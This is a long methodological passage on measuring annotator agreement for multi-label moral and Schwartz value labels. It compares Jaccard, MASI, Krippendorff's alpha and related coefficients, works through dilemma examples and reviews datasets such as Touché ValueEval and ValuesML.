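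Jaccard and MASI ignore the values that neither annotator chose, so the length of the list doesn't affect them. MASI also helps separate disagreements about detail from disagreements about substance. In the CIVICS statement about "LGBTphobic" laws, two annotators wrote only "anti-discrimination" and the third added two more specific labels. The Jaccard similarity between the short and long answers is 1/3, the same as for A and B, but MASI is 2/9 instead of 1/9 because the long answer contains the short one. The factors of 2/3 and 1/3 are conventions, though, and can lower scores sharply. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) uses these factors for toxicity labels, where an annotator who chose only "hatespeech" would score 1/3 against one who chose both "fearspeech" and "hatespeech".

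All three measures also treat the labels as unrelated, so "hatespeech" is as far from "fearspeech" as it is from "normal". Researchers who want to give partial credit for similar labels have to use a distance function that places those labels closer together.

### Krippendorff's alpha for sets

Subtracting any of these similarities from 1 gives a distance that alpha can use. Observed disagreement is the average distance between answers to the same dilemma. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two answers in the collection, including answers to different dilemmas, so the calculation needs at least two dilemmas.

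The second dilemma is whether to take the car keys from a father whose eyesight is failing. A and B both answer {care, freedom} and C answers {care}. The six answers now form 15 pairs, six of which pair two answers to the same dilemma. The Jaccard distances for those six are 2/3, 1/3 and 3/4 for the sick-day request and 0, 1/2 and 1/2 for the car keys, an average of 0.458. Answers to different dilemmas have little in common, so the average over all 15 pairs is higher, at 0.728. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.458/0.728 = 0.37.

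| Distance | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.833 | 0.933 | 0.11 |
| MASI | 0.616 | 0.820 | 0.25 |
| Jaccard | 0.458 | 0.728 | 0.37 |
| Hamming, 10 values | 0.133 | 0.253 | 0.47 |

The same six answers give an alpha between 0.11 and 0.47, depending on which distance is used, though two dilemmas are far too few to judge anyone's reliability. Alpha does correct for the length of the value list. With 54 values, the observed and expected Hamming distances shrink by the same factor, so alpha stays at 0.47.

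Researchers can also change alpha by choosing which items to include. For *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues had crowd workers assign one or more emotions to each of 27,854 recordings of actors. Alpha with MASI distance was 0.413. They then removed the recordings with the least agreement, using a threshold chosen to bring alpha above 0.667. Alpha was 0.692 on the remaining 14,182. These recordings were probably clearer, since the labels matched the emotion assigned to the actor 77.2% of the time, compared with 59.2% before the removal. But removing disagreements is bound to raise alpha, so 0.692 does not predict how well people would agree on new recordings. The same filter could remove many of the most interesting cases from a collection of dilemmas.

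Looking at the kinds of disagreement behind the coefficient often helps. In *Auto-Features* (2026), Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues asked students to link phrases in car adverts to a list of features, choosing as many as applied or none. The students' alpha with MASI was 0.556, with a 95% interval from 0.463 to 0.642. Of 118 pairs of answers, 62 were identical, 30 overlapped and 26 had nothing in common. In 23 of those 26, one student had linked the phrase to a feature and the other to nothing. The students had chosen entirely different features in only three pairs.

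MASI gives 0 to all 26. For value labels, this would score an annotator who saw no value in a dilemma the same as one who saw the wrong value. The two problems need different remedies, so researchers should count them separately. They also need a rule for cases where both annotators name no value, because Jaccard then divides zero by zero. It is natural to count these cases as full agreement, but this can raise the average a lot if many texts express no value.

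### Hamming agreement as a weighted average

Researchers can also calculate a separate coefficient for each value, as Hoover and colleagues did for the tweets. In October 2026, Menzner and Leidner showed that this is closely related to comparing whole sets by Hamming agreement. Hamming agreement is the average of the observed agreement on each value, and its chance agreement is the average of the chance agreement on each value. Putting these averages into the usual formula gives a weighted average of the separate coefficients:

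overall coefficient = sum of (weight × coefficient for each value) / sum of weights

The weight of each value is one minus its chance agreement. If we calculate chance agreement as Fleiss's kappa does, a value that annotators tick at a pooled rate *p* has a weight of 2*p*(1 − *p*). The weight is 0.5 for a value ticked half the time, about 0.04 for one ticked 2% of the time, and zero for one never ticked.

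The overall coefficient can therefore look healthy even if annotators can't recognise the rare values. Suppose they tick care half the time and agree on it well, but tick purity at random on 2% of dilemmas:

| Chance model | Care | Purity | Weights of care and purity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled frequencies | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.50, 0.04 | 0.74 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.50, 0.96 | 0.90 |
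| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.86 |

With pooled frequencies, the random ticks barely lower the result. With AC1 they raise it, because purity has a higher score and a greater weight than care. A project that cares equally about both values should report the two coefficients for pooled frequencies, 0.80 and 0.00, instead of an overall figure.

Menzner and Leidner illustrate their method with four sentences from news articles. Three annotators could label each sentence with any of 31 kinds of bias, such as "political bias" or "word choice bias", but they used only 11.

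| | Observed agreement | Pooled frequencies | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 labels | 0.914 | 0.232 | 0.903 | 0.828 |
| Only the 11 labels used | 0.758 | 0.232 | 0.646 | 0.515 |
| Lowest possible with all 31 | 0.849 | −0.344 | 0.831 | 0.699 |

The coefficient from pooled frequencies does not change when we drop the unused labels, because they had no weight. AC1 falls from 0.903 to 0.646 and PABAK from 0.828 to 0.515. According to Menzner and Leidner, the full list is appropriate if the annotators really considered all 31 kinds of bias, and dropping labels afterwards can hide that the list was too long.

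The bottom row shows how low each figure could have gone, given how often the annotators used each label. They ticked only 28 of 372 boxes, so they were bound to agree on most of the rest. Even with as little overlap as possible, AC1 would have been 0.83, which makes 0.903 much less impressive. All three coefficients are 43% of the way from their minimum to perfect agreement, because they measure the same answers on different scales.

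The example is also too small for any of these numbers to be stable. All three annotators chose "faulty analogy bias" for one sentence, and nobody used it elsewhere. Without that label, the coefficient from pooled frequencies would fall from 0.23 to 0.14. On the full example, Krippendorff's alpha with Hamming distance would be about 0.30 rather than 0.23, because its small-sample adjustment matters with only twelve answers.

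### Random answers in simulations

Menzner and Leidner also generated artificial labels to test the measures on annotators of known quality. They varied the numbers of annotators (3 to 10), texts (20 to 100) and labels (5 to 25), and averaged 540 results for each condition. In some conditions the annotators answered at random, and in others they answered correctly except for mistakes on 10% of decisions.

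| Annotators | How often a label applies | Pooled frequencies | AC1 | PABAK | MASI similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Random | 50% | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Random | 80% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 10% mistakes | 20% | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 10% mistakes | 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 10% mistakes | 80% | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

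MASI similarity is hard to interpret without a correction for chance, because annotators who each choose many labels will overlap even if they choose at random. Random annotators score 0.79 when most labels apply, which is higher than the 0.69 that careful annotators score when few labels apply.

This is a good reason not to report average MASI similarity alone. But the simulations provide little evidence about alpha with MASI distance, which corrects for chance and was not tested. The simulated labels were also independent, while real values tend to occur together, as when a dilemma about a friend involves both loyalty and care.

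Hamming agreement ignores such connections. If two annotators label 100 dilemmas and disagree about loyalty in 20 and about honesty in 20, they agree about both values in 80 dilemmas when the disagreements fall in the same 20, but in only 60 when they fall in entirely different ones. Every coefficient based on Hamming agreement is the same in both cases, so a researcher who wants to know how often annotators saw the same conflict has to count those cases directly.

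### Augmented kappa, bootstrapping and pairs of categories

Researchers had proposed several other coefficients for multiple labels, each designed for a somewhat different problem.

Rosenberg and Binkowski (2004), in *Augmenting the kappa statistic to determine interannotator reliability*, used 380 emails that annotators had sorted into ten types, such as "question" or "social chat". An email could have a primary and a secondary label. Their augmented kappa splits each annotator's vote between the two labels, multiplies the two annotators' votes for each label they share and adds up the results. For example, if annotator A chooses loyalty and honesty, annotator B chooses honesty and fairness, and the labels have equal weight, each gives half a vote to honesty. Their observed agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

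But A would score only 0.5 against another annotator who gave the same answer. The method in effect assumes that each text has one true label and that a second label expresses doubt. This is wrong for dilemmas, where naming two values is usually the correct answer. In Menzner and Leidner's simulations, annotators who agreed perfectly had an augmented kappa of 0.38 when each label applied 20% of the time, and 0.04 at 80%.

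Augmented kappa is more useful for diagnosing disagreements. Rosenberg and Binkowski recalculated it with different weights for the secondary label and compared the results for each email. Average kappa was 0.299 when they ignored secondary labels and 0.281 when they weighted both labels equally, so counting the second label did not raise agreement overall. On 47 emails, however, agreement was higher with equal weights, most often because annotators had chosen the same two labels in the opposite order. If two people label the sick-day request "loyalty, then honesty" and "honesty, then loyalty", this comparison shows that they see the same values but rank them differently.

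In *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-Label Annotations*, Marchal, Scholman and colleagues (2022) studied labels for how sentences relate to each other, where two readings can both be right. If any shared label counts as agreement, annotators who name more labels will agree more often by chance. With five equally common categories and two labels from each annotator, two random answers share a label 70% of the time. The researchers therefore estimated chance agreement by bootstrapping. They generated random answers for each annotator, keeping that person's usual label preferences and number of labels, and counted how often the answers overlapped.

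The correction lowers the coefficient considerably. If two annotators each give every text two labels and share at least one on 90% of texts, the simple approach gives a coefficient of about 0.87 and the bootstrap gives 0.67. If they share at least one on 60% of texts, the simple approach gives about 0.5, but the bootstrapped coefficient is negative because random answers would overlap more often.

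Counting one shared label as full agreement suits researchers who plan to keep only one label per text, the case Marchal and colleagues mainly consider. It works poorly for a conflict between values, because dropping one value removes one side of the conflict. A, B and C would count as agreeing perfectly because they all named honesty, even though B left out loyalty, the main reason to lie. Marchal and colleagues also offer a bootstrapped version of F1, which penalises labels that only one annotator chose. Before the correction for chance, A and B score 0.5, A and C 0.8, and B and C 0.4.

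Menzner and Leidner object that these bootstrapped measures ignore shared "no" answers, and that a simulated chance term is harder to interpret than a formula. Whether the first objection applies depends on the task. Ignoring shared "no" answers may be an advantage when the list has 54 values and most of them have nothing to do with a given dilemma.

*An Agreement Measure for Determining Inter-Annotator Reliability of Human Judgements* (Bhowmick, Mitra and Basu, 2008) compares annotators on every pair of categories. Ten values make 45 pairs. Two annotators agree on a pair, such as loyalty and fairness, only if they gave the same answer on both values. A and B agree on the 28 pairs that include neither loyalty nor fairness, so their observed agreement is 28/45, or 0.62. This measure is stricter than Hamming agreement, but it still rises with the length of the list, to 0.93 for 54 values.

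Bhowmick and colleagues' chance correction overestimates chance agreement. They count "loyalty but not fairness" and "fairness but not loyalty" as different answers when calculating observed agreement, but as the same answer when calculating chance agreement. By the published formulas, annotators who tick every value at random 20% of the time would score about −0.1 instead of 0. In Menzner and Leidner's simulations they score almost exactly 0, so the two papers probably calculated slightly different coefficients.

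Bhowmick and colleagues applied their measure to 1,000 newspaper sentences that three people had labelled with six emotions, and got 0.738. They also counted how often one annotator chose one emotion where another chose a different one. Annotators most often mixed up anger and disgust, in 39 cases. A similar count for values would be easy to make and would show, for example, whether some annotators often choose authority where others choose loyalty.

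Menzner and Leidner also tried these measures on their four news sentences. Augmented kappa was 0.253, the pairwise coefficient 0.281, bootstrapped F1 0.366 and uncorrected MASI similarity 0.509. Because the measures count different things as agreement, none of the four figures is the true level.

### Attaching each value to an option

None of these measures records which option a value supports. Two more annotators, D and E, both label the sick-day request {loyalty, care}. D thinks loyalty to the friend is a reason to lie and care is a reason to refuse. E thinks loyalty to the colleagues who covered the shift is a reason to refuse and care is a reason to lie. They disagree about the role of both values, but the distance between their answers is zero on every measure.

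Researchers can fix this by making each label a combination of a value and an option. D's answer becomes {loyalty–lie, care–refuse} and E's becomes {loyalty–refuse, care–lie}. The first three annotators might answer as follows:

- **A:** loyalty–lie, honesty–refuse
- **B:** honesty–refuse, fairness–refuse
- **C:** loyalty–lie, honesty–refuse, care–lie

There are now 20 possible labels, two for each value.

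| Annotators | Jaccard, values only | Jaccard, values and options | Hamming, values only | Hamming, values and options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B and C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| D and E | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Jaccard similarity and MASI both fall from 1 to 0 for D and E. Neither measure changes for the other annotators, because they attached every value they shared to the same option. Hamming agreement is less helpful. It rises for the first three pairs only because the list of labels is longer, and D and E still score 0.80 although they have no label in common.

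The new labels also show that B may not see the request as a dilemma at all, which the list {honesty, fairness} could not have shown. A and B each named two values, but A's favour different responses, while both of B's are reasons to refuse.

However, a score of 0 no longer shows what D and E disagree about. They would also score 0 if D had named loyalty and care and E had named fairness and purity. It is therefore better to report separately how well annotators agree on which values are present and how often they choose the same option for a value that both named. For D and E, the first figure is perfect and the second is 0 out of 2. The second figure needs its own correction for chance and leaves out any value that only one annotator named. Those may be the values whose role is hardest to judge.

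Some values support both options, so an annotator who thinks care is a reason both to lie and to refuse can tick both labels. The options also need names that apply across dilemmas, because "loyalty–lie" doesn't apply to the dilemma about the car keys. ValuePrism's "support" and "oppose" marks avoid this problem.

The main drawback of splitting each value label by the option it supports is that each label becomes rarer. If annotators mark loyalty in 8% of dilemmas and it supports each option half the time, each new label appears in 4%. Under Krippendorff's rule, the project then needs about 3,125 dilemmas instead of 780. A small project can still record which option each value supports, but it should probably calculate agreement on the options for all values together.

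### What to report

Readers can interpret a coefficient for sets of values only if they know how the researchers obtained it. A report should state:

- **The list and the form.** Readers need the full list of values and any limit on how many an annotator could choose. They also need to know whether annotators had to answer yes or no for every value. If they picked from a menu, an unchosen value may be one that they never considered.
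- **How many values each annotator named.** If C regularly names three and A two, part of their disagreement is about when a value is important enough to mention.
- **The distance and the chance model.** "Krippendorff's alpha" is not enough without the distance. The report should also explain how it treats empty and missing answers. Menzner and Leidner warn that a missing answer is not a "no".
- **Results for each value.** These should include how often annotators chose the value and how well they agreed on it, since the overall figure may give it hardly any weight.
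- **The kinds of disagreement.** Researchers can count how many pairs of answers were identical, how many differed only because one annotator added values, how many overlapped in part and how many had nothing in common. Cases in which one annotator named no value belong in a separate count. James also recommends checking whether disagreement varies between groups of annotators.
- **Options.** If annotators did not say which option each value supports, the report should make clear that agreement on values does not extend to the reasons for acting.
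- **Exclusions.** If the researchers removed texts because annotators disagreed about them, they should give the coefficient from before the removal as well.
- **A confidence interval.** Three annotators answering about ten values in 100 dilemmas make 3,000 decisions, but those decisions are not independent. A bootstrap should therefore redraw whole dilemmas with all their answers. Redrawing single decisions would usually make the interval too narrow.

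## Experts and crowd workers labelling Schwartz values in arguments and political texts

Annotators could assign several values to the same text in two large collections labelled with Schwartz's values. In one, crowd workers read short arguments and answered a yes-or-no question about each value. In the other, experts read news articles and party manifestos and highlighted the passages they thought expressed a value. Both projects report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.49, but the two figures measure rather different things.

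### Fifty-four questions about each argument

Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, collected 5,270 arguments, each with a conclusion and a premise for or against it. One premise for the conclusion "We should adopt an austerity regime", for example, is that austerity would reduce the country's deficit. Their list of 54 values is more concrete than Schwartz's nineteen. It includes "have no debts", "have a stable society" and "be honest", which the moral foundations lack.

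Workers considered one value at a time. They imagined someone making the argument and being asked why that was good, then judged whether the person might answer, for example, "Because it is good to have no debts." They were told that one to five values were typical and that they should avoid choosing more than ten. Three workers labelled each argument, and alpha averaged 0.49 across the values. Workers spent 2 minutes 40 seconds on an argument, or about three seconds per question. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once, and note that workers sometimes confused values despite the descriptions.

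Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, used the same form to extend the collection to 9,324 arguments. Alpha was 0.41 for the 4,780 new arguments, some of which came from harder sources, including a thousand-year-old collection of Islamic sermons and sayings. The two papers may also differ in how alpha was calculated, since the earlier one gives an average over values and the later one an overall figure. The researchers combined the workers' answers with MACE, a program that gives more weight to workers it estimates to be reliable. One expert then reviewed 727 arguments on which workers had disagreed.

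In the final labels, 94% of the arguments have at least two values, and the average is about four. Annotators were asked what would justify the speaker's position, so an argument's values should all support the same side, and having several doesn't mean that it contains a conflict. Kiesel and colleagues give the example of someone who says that social media makes people less polite but makes life much easier. A comfortable life is the justification, and the form has nowhere to record politeness, which the speaker is willing to give up.

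Researchers could find such conflicts by comparing the values in arguments for a conclusion with those in arguments against it. This might also work for dilemmas if annotators labelled the values in the best argument for telling the sick-day lie and in the best argument for refusing, which would show which option each value supports.

### Experts marking passages in political texts

For ValuesML, Scharfbillig and colleagues recruited 66 annotators with research experience in human or cultural values to label 2,648 texts (74,231 sentences) in nine languages. Most of the texts were news articles, and 294 were excerpts from the manifestos of 70 parties. The coordinator for each language picked articles that seemed likely to express values, so the agreement figures do not apply to ordinary news.

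The annotators first studied *Values in News and Political Manifestos* (2024), a guide by Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues to the nineteen values. They then practised on flashcards, each showing a sentence and several candidate values. They picked the dominant value or values and said whether the sentence presented them as attained or constrained. The 238 English cards had four levels of difficulty, from clear sentences with few options to sentences that depended heavily on context. The team revised or dropped cards when it could not agree on the answer. Finally, all the annotators labelled the same speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and discussed their answers within their language groups.

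During the year of labelling, the language coordinators met the central team every week to rule on hard cases, and the team added the rulings to the guide. Agreement, measured by alpha, stayed fairly stable in each language even as the rulings accumulated. New kinds of hard cases may have kept appearing, or much of the disagreement may have been impossible to settle with rulings.

| Language | Annotators | Alpha, ten values | Alpha, nineteen values |
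|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.696 | 0.680 |
| French | 6 | 0.685 | 0.656 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.610 | 0.609 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 0.557 | 0.533 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.495 | 0.473 |
| Turkish | 9 | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Dutch | 4 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| English | 10 | 0.409 | 0.371 |
| German | 10 | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| All | 66 | 0.546 | 0.486 |

With nineteen values, only the Greek group's alpha is above the traditional minimum of 0.667, and it is twice the German group's. Group size does not explain this, because the Dutch group was the smallest and also had a low alpha. Each group had its own texts and fortnightly meetings, so the Greek texts may have been clearer, or the Greek annotators may have developed shared habits. Having two groups label translations of the same texts would help separate these explanations.

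Expertise seems to raise agreement only a little. Scharfbillig and colleagues, citing Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya (2023), *Detecting value-expressive text posts in Russian social media*, report that experts' alpha is typically 0.10 to 0.11 higher than non-experts'. They chose experts mainly because experts' judgements follow the theory more closely, which affects validity more than agreement. They also compared the annotators' own value priorities with their labels and found only weak and unsystematic associations, which suggests that the experts did not simply find their own values in the texts.

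### Passages that only one annotator marked

The ValuesML alphas cover only cases where two annotators highlighted passages that share at least half their words. In one example that counts as a disagreement, an annotator highlighted a clause about hiring qualified drivers to get children to school safely and labelled it as universal concern for others. Another highlighted a longer passage containing that clause and labelled it as societal security. The half-overlap rule is reasonable because requiring identical passages would have roughly halved the number of pairs and changed alpha by only about 0.02.

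If one annotator highlights a passage and the other highlights nothing there, alpha excludes the passage. This is a serious omission because about half of the sentences in the published data express no value, so much of the work is deciding whether a sentence expresses one at all.

Suppose Ana and Ben each highlight 50 passages, and choose the same value for 60% of the passages where their highlights overlap. With nineteen values, chance agreement is about 0.08, by a rough estimate from how often each value occurs in the published data. Alpha is then about 0.57, however rarely they highlight the same passages:

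| Passages both marked | Same value chosen | Passages either marked | Full agreement, as a share of these | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 27 | 55 | 49% | 0.57 |
| 25 | 15 | 75 | 20% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 6 | 90 | 7% | 0.57 |

It would be better to report separately how often annotators mark the same passages and how often they then choose the same value. Dobrinoiu and colleagues measured agreement on passages, but for arguments rather than values. Five annotators picked out the argument in each Dutch comment on energy policy. The researchers scored each annotator's selections against another's, treating the other's as correct, and the average F1 was only 0.24.

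The crowd workers' alpha includes one-sided cases because they answered a question about every value, so a "yes" from one worker and a "no" from another counted as a disagreement. The experts' alpha of 0.486 would probably have been lower if it had included such cases. On the other hand, the crowd workers had 54 values to consider. The similar alphas are therefore not evidence that crowd workers label values as reliably as experts.

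Scharfbillig and colleagues also calculated PABAK, which gave much the same results as Cohen's kappa. This is unsurprising, because leaving out unmarked text removes most of the matching "no" answers that make the two coefficients differ.

### The dominant-value rule

The rule that annotators should prefer the most directly expressed value when in doubt can raise agreement by hiding a conflict between values. For example, a news article might say, "The curfew will keep the streets safe, though everyone must be home by ten." This directly expresses societal security but also implies a loss of freedom, which only one of two annotators might label. If both follow the rule and label only security, they agree, but their labels don't show the conflict between security and freedom.

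The rule of naming only the dominant value can also lower agreement. Two annotators who both see security and freedom in a text would agree fully if they named both, but disagree fully if each named a different one as dominant. The Weibo guide recommended labelling each foundation separately for a similar reason. A comparison group working without the rule would have shown how much it raised agreement.

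According to the counts in *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), 38,064 sentences in the published data express at least one value, but only 4,417 of them (12%) express more than one. Among the crowd-labelled arguments, the share was 94%. The texts differ, and the crowd workers had a longer list of values, but the format surely explains much of the gap. Some conflicts between values still appear across a whole text, because an article has about 28 sentences on average and can express security in one and freedom in the next.

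The dominant-value rule also weakens a useful check on the labels. Schwartz's theory predicts that neighbouring values appear together more often than opposing ones, and Scharfbillig and colleagues found some support for this. Stimulation and hedonism, which are neighbours, occur in the same sentence 1.42 times as often as expected by chance, while stimulation and conformity, which are opposites, do so only 0.27 times as often. But tradition and conformity, also neighbours, have a ratio of 0.33, lower than the 0.64 for self-direction and conformity, which are opposites. The rule is a likely cause, because annotators have to choose when two similar values fit a sentence, so they seldom record both.

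The label for attainment could show a trade-off between two values, but few sentences have two. In the curfew sentence, security is attained and freedom constrained, so the two labels together would show what the curfew protects and what it restricts. The labels would also help with an example from the University of Helsinki's *Agree to Disagree*, in which both sides of a debate on self-driving vehicles could claim to defend "independence", because supporters could say that the vehicles increase it and opponents that they reduce it. However, "constrained" does not mean that the speaker opposes the value, since politicians who warn of rising crime usually want more security.

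The reported alphas measure agreement on the choice of value but not on the attainment label. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a competition for programs trained on the ValuesML data, provides some indirect evidence about that label. The best programs had an average F1 of 0.83 for telling attained from constrained, but only 0.39 for finding the values. Annotators may have used the attainment label more consistently than they chose values, although a choice between two answers is also much easier to guess.

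### How curators settled disagreements

Experienced researchers then merged the annotators' labels into a single set, a step called curation. If two annotators had marked the same passage with the same value and attainment label, the project accepted their answer automatically. Text that neither had marked counted as expressing no value. Curators settled the remaining cases by choosing a label, changing where the passage began or ended, or discarding it. INCEpTION, the annotation software, used colours to show them where the annotators had agreed. Curators relied on the guide and earlier rulings, and took the hardest cases to the project team.

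The published labels are therefore more uniform than an alpha of 0.486 suggests, because alpha was calculated before curation. The curators probably removed many careless mistakes and treated similar cases alike, but alpha doesn't measure how reliable their decisions were. Testing that would require two curators to settle the same disagreements separately. Even then, their agreement might partly reflect earlier discussions, as with the CIVICS annotators. About 12% of the texts had only one annotator, so their labels couldn't be compared.

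Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that curation may favour consistent interpretations over real differences between annotators. This is a significant loss for the study of value conflicts. If one expert labels the curfew sentence as security and another as freedom, their disagreement may be the best sign that both values are at stake. A curator who picks one label removes that sign, so anyone looking for conflicts would need the original annotations.

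### Neighbouring values and distances on the circle

When Scharfbillig and colleagues merged the nineteen values into ten, the overall alpha rose from 0.486 to 0.546. Merging removes disagreements between parts of the same broad value, such as personal and societal security, but it also raises chance agreement, from about 0.08 to about 0.13 by the same rough estimate as before. Together, the alphas and chance estimates imply that annotators matched on about 53% of overlapping passages with nineteen values and 61% with ten, so only about a sixth of their disagreements were between parts of the same broad value.

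Even that may be too high for a typical language. The gap between the two alphas averages 0.03 across the nine languages and never exceeds 0.055, so the overall gap of 0.06 must come partly from pooling the languages.

Most disagreements were therefore between values that remain separate on the shorter list. Touché's definitions show why some of these are hard to tell apart. Protecting a vulnerable group can count as societal security if the motive is to prevent danger, or as universal concern if the motive is empathy or justice. The sentence about school bus drivers could be either, because the motive often isn't clear from a sentence about keeping children safe.

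For alpha to charge less for confusing neighbours, it needs a distance around Schwartz's circle. Yeste and Rosso space the nineteen values evenly and count the steps between two values by the shorter route:

distance = number of steps × 2/19

Neighbouring values are 0.11 apart, and values nine steps from each other, the maximum, are 0.95 apart. Yeste and Rosso designed this distance to make a program's predictions fit the theory better, but it would also work as the distance function in alpha.

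For example, suppose Ana and Ben each give one value to each of the same 100 passages, and use stimulation, hedonism, personal security and societal security equally often. Stimulation and hedonism are neighbours, as are the two security values, but the two pairs are an average of six steps apart. Ana and Ben disagree on 40 passages. If every disagreement is between neighbours, their average distance is 0.40 × 0.105 = 0.042. If every disagreement is between values from different pairs, it is 0.40 × 0.632 = 0.253. The expected distance is 0.344 in both cases.

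| Values that Ana and Ben confuse | Alpha, exact match | Alpha, circle distance |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Values from different pairs only | 0.47 | 0.27 |

Exact matching treats all disagreements alike, while the circle distance gives a smaller penalty when the two values are closer on the circle. But the circle describes which motivations are compatible, and annotators may confuse values for other reasons. Societal security and universal concern can be hard to tell apart in a text, yet they are seven steps apart in Touché's list, so the penalty for confusing them is 0.74.

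An alpha based on Schwartz's circle of values can also understate disagreement, which is the worse problem for dilemmas. Kiesel and colleagues place "be honest" under the caring part of benevolence and "have loyalty towards friends" under its dependability part, one step away. If one annotator labelled the sick-day request only with honesty and another only with loyalty, the distance between their labels would be just 0.11, even though the conflict between honesty and loyalty is what makes the request a dilemma. With ten values, both labels would become "benevolence" and the disagreement would disappear. An alpha based on the circle is best reported alongside exact matching, and it could be quite misleading for dilemmas.

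### Predicting which arguments divide annotators

In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the Touché23-ValueEval arguments using the crowd workers' original answers instead of the combined labels. One argument supports a multi-party political system because it would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked this to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. The researchers tested whether a program could predict such disagreements for eight common values, using the four annotators whose sets of labelled arguments overlapped most. They counted an argument as subjective for a value if at least one annotator differed from the others.

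Some programs predicted each annotator's labels and then checked whether the predictions differed. Their average F1 was at most 0.36, below the 0.51 for random guessing. This approach is fragile because a single wrong prediction can create a disagreement or hide one. Programs that predicted disagreement directly from the text reached an F1 of up to 0.80. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers balanced the data for these programs by adding paraphrased arguments, which they could not do for the others.

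The success of the direct programs suggests that some disagreement comes from the arguments themselves, not just from tired or careless workers. It does not show whether those arguments are vague, fall between two categories or expose real differences in outlook. Still, researchers could use such a program to decide which arguments need more annotators.

Dobrinoiu and colleagues looked for patterns in individual annotators instead. Their five annotators, who had hardly agreed on values, also rated each comment's sentiment on a five-point scale. Agreement on sentiment was low too, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.17. That measure is strict for a scale like this, because it counts "negative" and "very negative" as complete disagreement.

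They then had a language model predict the values that each person would choose. Its F1 averaged 0.22 when it had no information about the person, and 0.35 when it was given that person's labels for the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of the comment and of nine similar comments. Giving it only one of these four kinds of label did not reliably help. Five people and 50 comments are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the finding from the moral foundations tweets that annotators' labels follow personal patterns.

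### Agreement on whether a passage moralises

Annotators agree better on whether a text uses values to support a demand. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) defines a passage as moralising if it appeals to a moral value to support a demand, as in "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals." A neutral report about research on child poverty does not count, even if it uses similar vocabulary. Two annotators with a background in linguistics independently judged German passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. The students who labelled tweets had a median kappa of 0.32 for whether a tweet was non-moral.

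The task was fairly easy in some ways, since annotators answered one yes-or-no question and had a checklist with examples. The 0.71 figure also does not apply to the values in the corpus. One annotator labelled those and a second person reviewed the labels, because having two people label every passage independently would have taken too long. Reviewers may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves, so this procedure can't show how well independent annotators would agree.

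Even the yes-or-no answers were less settled than 0.71 suggests. Three experts re-read passages in the test set that the project had labelled neutral and reclassified 278 as moralising. Five people then judged a sample of 150 passages, 73 (49%) of which were labelled moralising in the corpus. The three experts labelled an average of 38% as moralising, and the two students 23% to 24%. The experts also agreed with one another more than the students did. Becker and colleagues suggest that people with more experience of the project find more cases because its definition is broader than the everyday idea of moralising. If so, the experts' higher agreement partly reflects how well they had learned that definition.

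The corpus's annotators marked the demand as well as the value, and wrote out the demand themselves if the passage only implied it. In the example about meat, the labels show that care is a reason to stop eating it. The same scheme would be useful for dilemmas. For the sick-day request, it could link honesty to refusing and loyalty to lying. Researchers would still need independent labels to find out whether annotators agree on those links.

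## A thousand readers rating values in social media posts

The annotators who labelled Schwartz's values in arguments and news articles could only record a value or leave it out. Epstein and colleagues instead asked 1,079 participants in the United States to rate how strongly a post expresses each of the nineteen values, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (strongly). Each participant rated 30 posts, and a typical post had six raters. Graded ratings call for different measures of agreement than yes-or-no labels do, and the one the researchers chose suits their data badly.

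### Rating values by moving down a tree

A browser extension installed by 281 users of X (formerly Twitter) copied the 5,211 posts from their feeds. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, screened out incomprehensible and unsuitable posts and helped the researchers find posts likely to express the rarer values. The agreement figures therefore apply to posts selected partly for their values, as with the moral foundations tweets.

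Rating every value separately would have taken each person 570 decisions. To save time, the researchers arranged the values in a tree. Readers started with the broadest groups, such as outcomes for oneself and outcomes for others, and went on to narrower ones only within the groups they had marked. Values in the groups they hadn't marked stayed at 0. As a result, one early answer can settle many ratings. If Ben sees concern for others in a post and Ana does not, that one disagreement may make their ratings differ on caring, dependability and tolerance.

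Participants first practised on four invented posts and could not continue until they had found the right answers. They then rated four test posts about self-directed actions or face, and anyone who got fewer than two right had to stop. The test was easy to pass, since someone guessing would succeed 69% of the time if the answers were in effect yes or no. It also left out humility and caring, the two values on which readers later differed most.

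### Agreement with other readers and with a model

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare two readers' ratings of a post. It ranks each reader's nineteen ratings from highest to lowest and compares the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
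| A reader and GPT-4o as supplied | 0.165 |
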